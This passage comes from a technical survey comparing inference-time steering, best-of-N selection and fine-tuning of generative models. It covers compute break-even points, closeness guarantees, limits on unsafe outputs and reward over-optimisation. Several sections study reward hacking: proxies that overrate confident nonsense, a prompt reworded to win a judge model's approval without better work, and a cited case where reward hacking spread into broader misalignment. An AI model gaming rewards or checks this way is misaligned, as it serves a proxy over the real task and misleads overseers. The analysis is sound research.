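| DanceGRPO | 0.774 | 0.466 |
| MixGRPO | 0.839 | 0.390 |

Both fine-tuned models lost more variety than HyperAlign on both measures. As with Adjoint Matching, some of this loss may be correct, and the models in the table aren't matched on reward or KL divergence.

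Two experiments described earlier, neither on images, favored different methods. D-DOIT's steered DNA sequences earned a higher reward than those of the fine-tuned DRAKES, but in the two-dimensional test of Meta Flow Maps, fine-tuning came closer to the known target than steering did. Steering can therefore earn a higher reward with enough computation, though fine-tuning can be more accurate when the target is simple enough for a network to learn.

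### How many outputs make training cheaper

Suppose fine-tuning costs C_train once and each output of the tuned model then costs c_tuned. Steering costs C_value once, to train a value network if it needs one, and c_steered for each output. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

N = (C_train − C_value) / (c_steered − c_tuned)

outputs. *HyperAlign* reports that training its hypernetwork for Stable Diffusion v1.5 took 8 GPU-hours, as long as generating 178 images with the steering method DyMO or 240 with FreeDoM. Those methods therefore take about 162 and 120 seconds per image. If the trained model's own sampling time is small, these counts are close to the break-even points.

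Other steering methods are far cheaper. Zhu and colleagues' timings for DOIT on the same image generator, reported earlier, provide two more cases. Using 8 GPU-hours as the price of training, and assuming that the trained model samples as fast as the base model, gives the following:

| Steering method | Extra seconds per image | Break-even number of images |
|---|---|---|
| DyMO | About 160 | About 180 |
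| FreeDoM | About 120 | About 240 |
| DOIT, full rollouts | 38.3 | About 750 |
| DOIT, predicted outputs | 0.45 | About 64,000 |

The figures come from different papers and possibly different hardware, and the methods don't reach the same reward, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model for 460 steps, each with 128 problems and eight responses per problem, or 471,040 responses in all. Updating the weights requires a forward and a backward pass over each response, which by the usual estimate takes three times the arithmetic of generating it. Generating the responses and updating the weights therefore take as much computation as generating about 1.9 million responses. At Karan and Du's rate, power sampling requires 7.84 extra responses per output, so training uses less computation overall after about 240,000 outputs if all responses have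 the same length. For a sampler that adds only half a response per output, training uses less after about 3.8 million outputs.

These counts assume that both methods are good enough for the task. On AIME, power sampling didn't approach GRPO's accuracy, so its lower initial compute doesn't help someone who needs that accuracy. RL-REPLACE has no break-even point because it requires training first and then runs two models.

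The break-even count applies to each reward separately, so a laboratory that wants 100 images for each of 50 rewards would stay below every break-even point in the table, even though it generates 5,000 images in total. Steering can lose its compute advantage if each reward needs its own value network. Hu and colleagues' standard setup uses a value network as large as the generator. If training that network takes as much compute as fine-tuning the generator would, fine-tuning uses less compute from the first output.

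## What steering and fine-tuning each guarantee

The experiments above rarely measured how close a method's outputs came to the tilted distribution. Theory bounds this distance for some methods. The bounds with the fewest assumptions apply to methods that score only finished outputs and so need no value function.

### Choosing among finished outputs

Best-of-N samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16, whatever the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) quotes this bound. Best-of-N generally doesn't match the tilted distribution for any N, because it uses only the ranking of the rewards and the tilted distribution also depends on their sizes. In the toy model with outputs A, B and C, the highest possible value of the objective J at β = 1 is 0.684. Best-of-N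 comes closest at N = 3, where J is 0.649.

Self-normalised resampling, or soft best-of-N, replaces the hard choice with a random one. It picks candidate i with probability

λ_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ exp(r_j/β).

Its output distribution p_N converges to p* as N grows. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, cite a proof that KL(p*‖p_N) is of order 1/N. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, add a guarantee for every N:

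KL(p_N‖p) ≤ KL(p*‖p).

With too few candidates, the sampler changes the base model too little, never too much. One-sample gradient guidance for diffusion models has no such limit, and in the Gaussian example it moved too far from the base model. The proof for the sampler requires KL(p*‖p) to be finite but doesn't require an upper limit on the reward. A user can also monitor the distance from the base model by computing log N minus the entropy of the λ's. The average of this quantity is an upper bound on KL(p_N‖p) and exceeds KL(p*‖p) by less than log 2.

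A sampler that errs toward the base model can still be far from the target. In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β = 0.1. The tilted distribution produces a rewarded output 96% of the time. Soft best-of-N does so 9% of the time with 100 candidates, 61% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000.

The obstacle is coverage, the probability that the base model assigns to good outputs. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) notes that if this probability is at least γ for every prompt, then (1/γ)·log(1/ε) draws from the base model include a good output with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,600 draws.

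Value-based steering avoids many of these draws but needs accurate value estimates. VGB's theorems require exact final rewards and value estimates that are either within a fixed factor of the truth or close to it on average. In Madhow and colleagues' bound for diffusion samplers, the accuracy requirement becomes exponentially stricter as β falls.

For fine-tuning, the shortfall identity bounds the output error when the shortfall is small, but no theorem guarantees a small shortfall for a real network. A developer can partially check a language model by comparing the penalised reward across its outputs. At the optimum every output has the same penalised reward, so any spread reveals an error. However, a model that has lost half of the tilted distribution and kept the rest in proportion also passes this check, because its penalised reward is lower by the same amount on every output it still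 produces. Only a separate estimate of Z would expose the loss, and Z is hard to estimate when rewards are rare.

### Limits on bad outputs

For safety, the share of bad outputs matters more than overall closeness. One way to limit that share is to set a target for the mean reward. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) chooses, for each prompt, the weakest tilt that reaches such a target. If a finite tilt can reach the target, the resulting distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all distributions that meet the target.

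Suppose a classifier gives unsafe outputs a reward of −1 and safe ones 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by exp(−1/β), so β = 0.43 cuts the share of unsafe outputs from 1% to 0.1%. This holds if the sampling is exact and the classifier is right. If the classifier labels a fifth of the unsafe outputs as safe, no β brings the true share below 0.2%.

Rejection sampling can remove everything the classifier flags, and it needs few extra draws when the base model is mostly safe. But the system has to withhold each output until it is complete. Fine-tuning alone can't give the same guarantee. As Wahi points out, a softmax model with finite logits gives every possible text some probability, so training can make a flagged text very rare but not impossible.

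Some outcomes are worse than others, and a good average can hide a few disastrous ones. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer against the worst part of the distribution. Let the cost be c = −r. Their risk measure, conditional value-at-risk, is the average cost of the worst outputs, for example the worst 20%. They minimise a mixture of this and the mean cost, plus the usual KL penalty on paths. With all the weight on the worst 20%, the problem becomes ordinary tilting with the adjusted cost

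c_η(y) = η + 5·max(c(y) − η, 0),

and a one-dimensional search for the threshold η. Outputs that cost less than η count as equally good and keep their base proportions. Above η, every unit of cost counts five times. The frozen model and the sampler stay the same, and only the values change. Earlier work had already applied a similar threshold to fine-tuning.

Liang and Yu prove a finite-sample guarantee. For costs between 0 and 1, the error in the probability of any event is, with high probability, at most

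(exp(5/β)/(2β)) · √T · ε_v + (5/(4β)) · ε_η,

where T is the number of denoising steps, ε_v the root-mean-square value error and ε_η the threshold error. Both errors shrink as the training sample grows. With β = 1 and 50 steps, the value error has to be below 0.0002 to keep the first term under 0.1. Without risk aversion, 0.01 would be enough.

The guarantee bounds the sampler's distance from a risk-averse target, which doesn't directly cap bad outcomes. If the target produces some accident 1% of the time and the bound is 0.1, the sampler might produce it 11% of the time. The target's accident rate depends on the base model and β. The proof assumes bounded costs, a regression model that can represent the true function, and exact sampling of the corrected steps.

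In the experiments, neural networks estimated the values, and the sampler was SVDD, which picks from a limited number of candidates. On synthetic data with occasional extreme outputs, the results over ten runs were:

| Sampler | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 20% | Share above the base model's 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.37 | 8.38 | 19.4% |
| SVDD | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.95% |
| Risk-averse SVDD | 0.59 | 1.02 | None observed |

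Part of the gain probably comes from steering harder, because high costs count five times as much at the same β, and the lower mean cost fits this explanation. However, Liang and Yu report a better trade-off between tail costs and likelihood under the base model across penalty strengths from 0.5 to 10. On Stable Diffusion, the risk-averse version clearly improved the worst 20% of images when the reward was compressibility, but only slightly when it was an aesthetic score.

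### What each output costs, and what each new reward costs

Above the break-even counts in the previous section, a fine-tuned model uses less total computation than a steered one. But to fine-tune for several rewards, a developer normally has to train and store a separate model for each.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by training one model that users can later steer towards conflicting rewards. In its example, an output is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which favours 0, and another's is 1 − (1 − y)², which favours 1. Without a KL penalty, training on the average reward gives a model that always writes 0.5, and each user gets 0.75. If each user will apply best-of-2 with their own reward, the best model to train spreads its outputs evenly over the interval, and each user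 gets 0.83 on average.

### The same flawed optimum

Exact steering and exact fine-tuning produce the same distribution for the reward they receive, including its mistakes. Suppose a base model writes a poor answer 60% of the time, a good answer 39.9% of the time, and a piece of confident nonsense 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the others. The proxy reward, which is the one available for optimisation, gets the first two right but gives the nonsense a 2. Either exact method then produces:

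| Penalty strength | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.5% |
| β = 0.3 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 6.3% |
| β = 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.72 | 27% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 98% |

The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks near β = 0.31 and then collapses, which is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. An inexact method might do better by accident. A steered sampler that estimates values from ten rollouts will usually miss a rare nonsense answer with a high proxy reward, and fine-tuning might never sample it during training. But both would also tend to miss a rare answer that deserved its high score.

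Best-of-N behaves differently because the size of the overrating doesn't affect which sample it picks. Best-of-16 has a true reward of 0.98, above anything the exact tilt achieves, while best-of-1,000 falls to 0.37. If the proxy scored the nonsense 1.01 instead of 2, the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 would produce it only 0.3% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would still produce it 63% of the time.

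A pass/fail reward gives every accepted answer the same score, so exact tilting leaves the share of wrong answers among accepted ones unchanged from the base model, for every β. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this as a baseline for what training does. They trained a tiny transformer, without a KL penalty, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The model was small enough that they could compute every answer's probability.

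Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0%, although the ten runs varied so much that this increase could be chance. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in every run.

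This happens because all the problems share the same weights. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training raises that answer's probability on every problem, and when the checker rejects it, training lowers that probability on every problem. The effect disappeared when Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own parameters. Exact steering treats each prompt separately and would keep the 12.8%. A learned value network also shares weights across prompts, so it might reintroduce the effect. When repairing a checker, it helps to look for mistakes that the model repeats across prompts, because two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

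### Which method over-optimises more at equal KL

For a given reward and KL divergence, the distribution with the highest reward is a tilted one, so exact steering and exact fine-tuning give the same result, though inexact methods can differ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model as the ground truth and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. As KL divergence grew, reinforcement learning improved the gold score more slowly than best-of-N, and also over-optimised more slowly. The two methods looked similar when plotted against the proxy score. Some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning may come from changes that have little to do with reward, in which case equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation. The comparison doesn't show where value-based steering would fall.

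Fine-tuning methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates under these methods followed the curve d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve rises and then falls, and earlier work had found it for reinforcement learning.

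Freezing the weights doesn't prevent reward hacking either. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested ARGS, a token-by-token steering method. As the steering strength 1/β rose from 0.5 to 2, the model's reward score increased, but GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as the comparison answers less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward per token at 2 prevented this. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge model's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

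A limit on KL divergence helps only against exploits that the base model rarely produces. Raising an output's probability to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.76 if it starts at 0.1%, but only 0.51 if it starts at 10%. Wahi therefore argues that methods can't be ranked by vulnerability using their distance from the base model. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

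### Rules that trust high scores less

Some loss is unavoidable when the proxy reward is wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that for every selection method there are rewards for which it falls short of a better policy π* by at least ¼·√C·ε. Here ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs, and C is the average of π*(y)/p(y) over outputs of π*. If π* always writes one answer that the base model writes once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000, and an error of 0.05 can lose about 0.40 of reward. The limit comes from missing information, so it also applies to training on the same proxy.

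More data can reduce the error, but only for some kinds of reward. For pass/fail rewards from a known class, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a selector can learn to pick good answers with arbitrarily high probability exactly when the class has a finite "alignment dimension". The alignment dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class allows every possible combination of winners.

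Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large, and propose a sampler that avoids this by targeting a distribution other than the tilted one. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows much faster when a few outputs become far more likely than under the original model. The optimal weights then rise linearly with reward instead of exponentially. The h-transform works for any non-negative weights, so one could steer or fine-tune towards this target just as well.

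Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that neither kind of weight is best for every prompt. They bound the regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best policy. Three parts of the bound depend on the weights: the error from drawing finitely many candidates, the gain in proxy reward, and a distortion term

ε · √(1 + χ²(π‖p)).

The distortion term limits how much the proxy can overstate the improvement. In the nonsense example, the term is 0.15 at β = 0.3, and the actual overstatement is 0.13. At β = 0.1, the term and the overstatement are both 1.96.

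If many candidates score near the maximum, harder selection can gain little, so distortion matters most and linear weights are safer. If high scores are rare, the sampler needs exponential weights to favour them strongly enough. Best-of-Tails estimates from the top scores which case applies and sets a number α between 1 and 2 in the weight

w = [ 1 + (α − 1)·r/λ ]^(1/(α−1)),

where λ plays the role of β. This is linear at α = 2 and approaches exp(r/λ) as α approaches 1. With λ = 0.1, a candidate with the top score of 1 gets 11 times the weight of one with score 0 at α = 2, 36 times at α = 1.5, and about 22,000 times in the exponential limit. If we rescale the proxy rewards in the nonsense example to 0, 0.5 and 1, these settings give true rewards of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.72.

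Hsu and colleagues tested three language models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 candidates. With best-of-N and soft best-of-N, accuracy typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With linear weights, accuracy did not fall, but it stopped improving early and peaked lower than with Best-of-Tails. The theory compares upper bounds on regret rather than actual regret, so it gives a reason to use the rule but does not prove that the rule is best. The tail estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

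Wang and colleagues instead use a small amount of trustworthy data. Their method, SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), samples from a distribution proportional to p(y)^a·exp(b·r(y)) and fits the weights a and b on 200 examples with known answers. SLOP can pool several models in the same way. In a test on science questions with images, the fitted b became negative when the proxy was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing. A higher score then lowered an answer's chance of being sampled.

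On GSM8K word problems, they pooled the likelihoods of four small language models, each taking a turn at writing the candidates. The figures are accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 to 200 candidates:

| Model that writes the candidates | Alone | Strongest best-of-N | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
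| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from selection, and calibration adds at most three points. Calibration can correct only errors that appear in the calibration examples, but recalibrating a steered system means changing only a few numbers.

### What remains after deployment

The base model's behaviour returns exactly when an operator switches steering off, or when anyone runs the weights without the steering code. In the classifier example, the unsafe share would rise from 0.1% back to 1%. A company can enforce steering if it serves the model only through its own interface, but not if it publishes the weights.

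Fine-tuning needs access to the weights, while value-based steering of a language model typically needs its token probabilities. Best-of-N needs only finished outputs and a reward, so it also works through a commercial interface that returns only outputs. Once a developer has fine-tuned a model, every copy of the new weights has the new behaviour. Reversing it requires a copy of the old weights, or a low-rank update that the developer stored separately.

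The new weights also affect prompts that the developer never tested. The training objective averages reward and KL divergence over the training prompts, so even its exact optimum does not constrain the model's behaviour on other prompts. One possible result is forgetting, the unintended loss of abilities or variety. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give an extreme example in which a model penalised for toxic text during reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, may end up writing a single nonsensical but harmless sequence. The KL penalty rules this out at the exact optimum.

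In Karan and Du's 2025 experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score but raised Qwen2.5-Math's, so forgetting depends on the model as well as the method.

Fine-tuning can have side effects beyond lost skills. In the multiplication experiment, a mistake spread from some problems to others through the shared weights, and Li, Pandey and Chen cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking in production training led to broader misalignment. Steering can also make a model behave badly while it is on, but it doesn't change the weights.

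The table compares the methods on all four questions:

| Question | Choosing among finished outputs | Value-based steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close do outputs come to the tilted distribution? | Soft best-of-N approaches it as N grows, without moving further from the base model than p* does. Best-of-N generally misses it. | Exact values and exact sampling reach it. Value errors can build up over many steps or at small β. | The exact optimum reaches it. Real training may fall short or lose modes. |
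| What does each output cost? | N runs of the model | At least one run, plus value estimates | One run, after a training run for each reward |
| What happens when the reward is wrong? | A larger N finds more overrated outputs. | Exact steering reaches the flawed optimum. The operator can weaken or recalibrate it at once. | Exact training reaches the same flawed optimum. Shared weights can spread or suppress mistakes, and a correction usually needs retraining. |
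| What persists after deployment? | Nothing in the weights | Nothing in the weights | The new behaviour and its side effects, in every copy |
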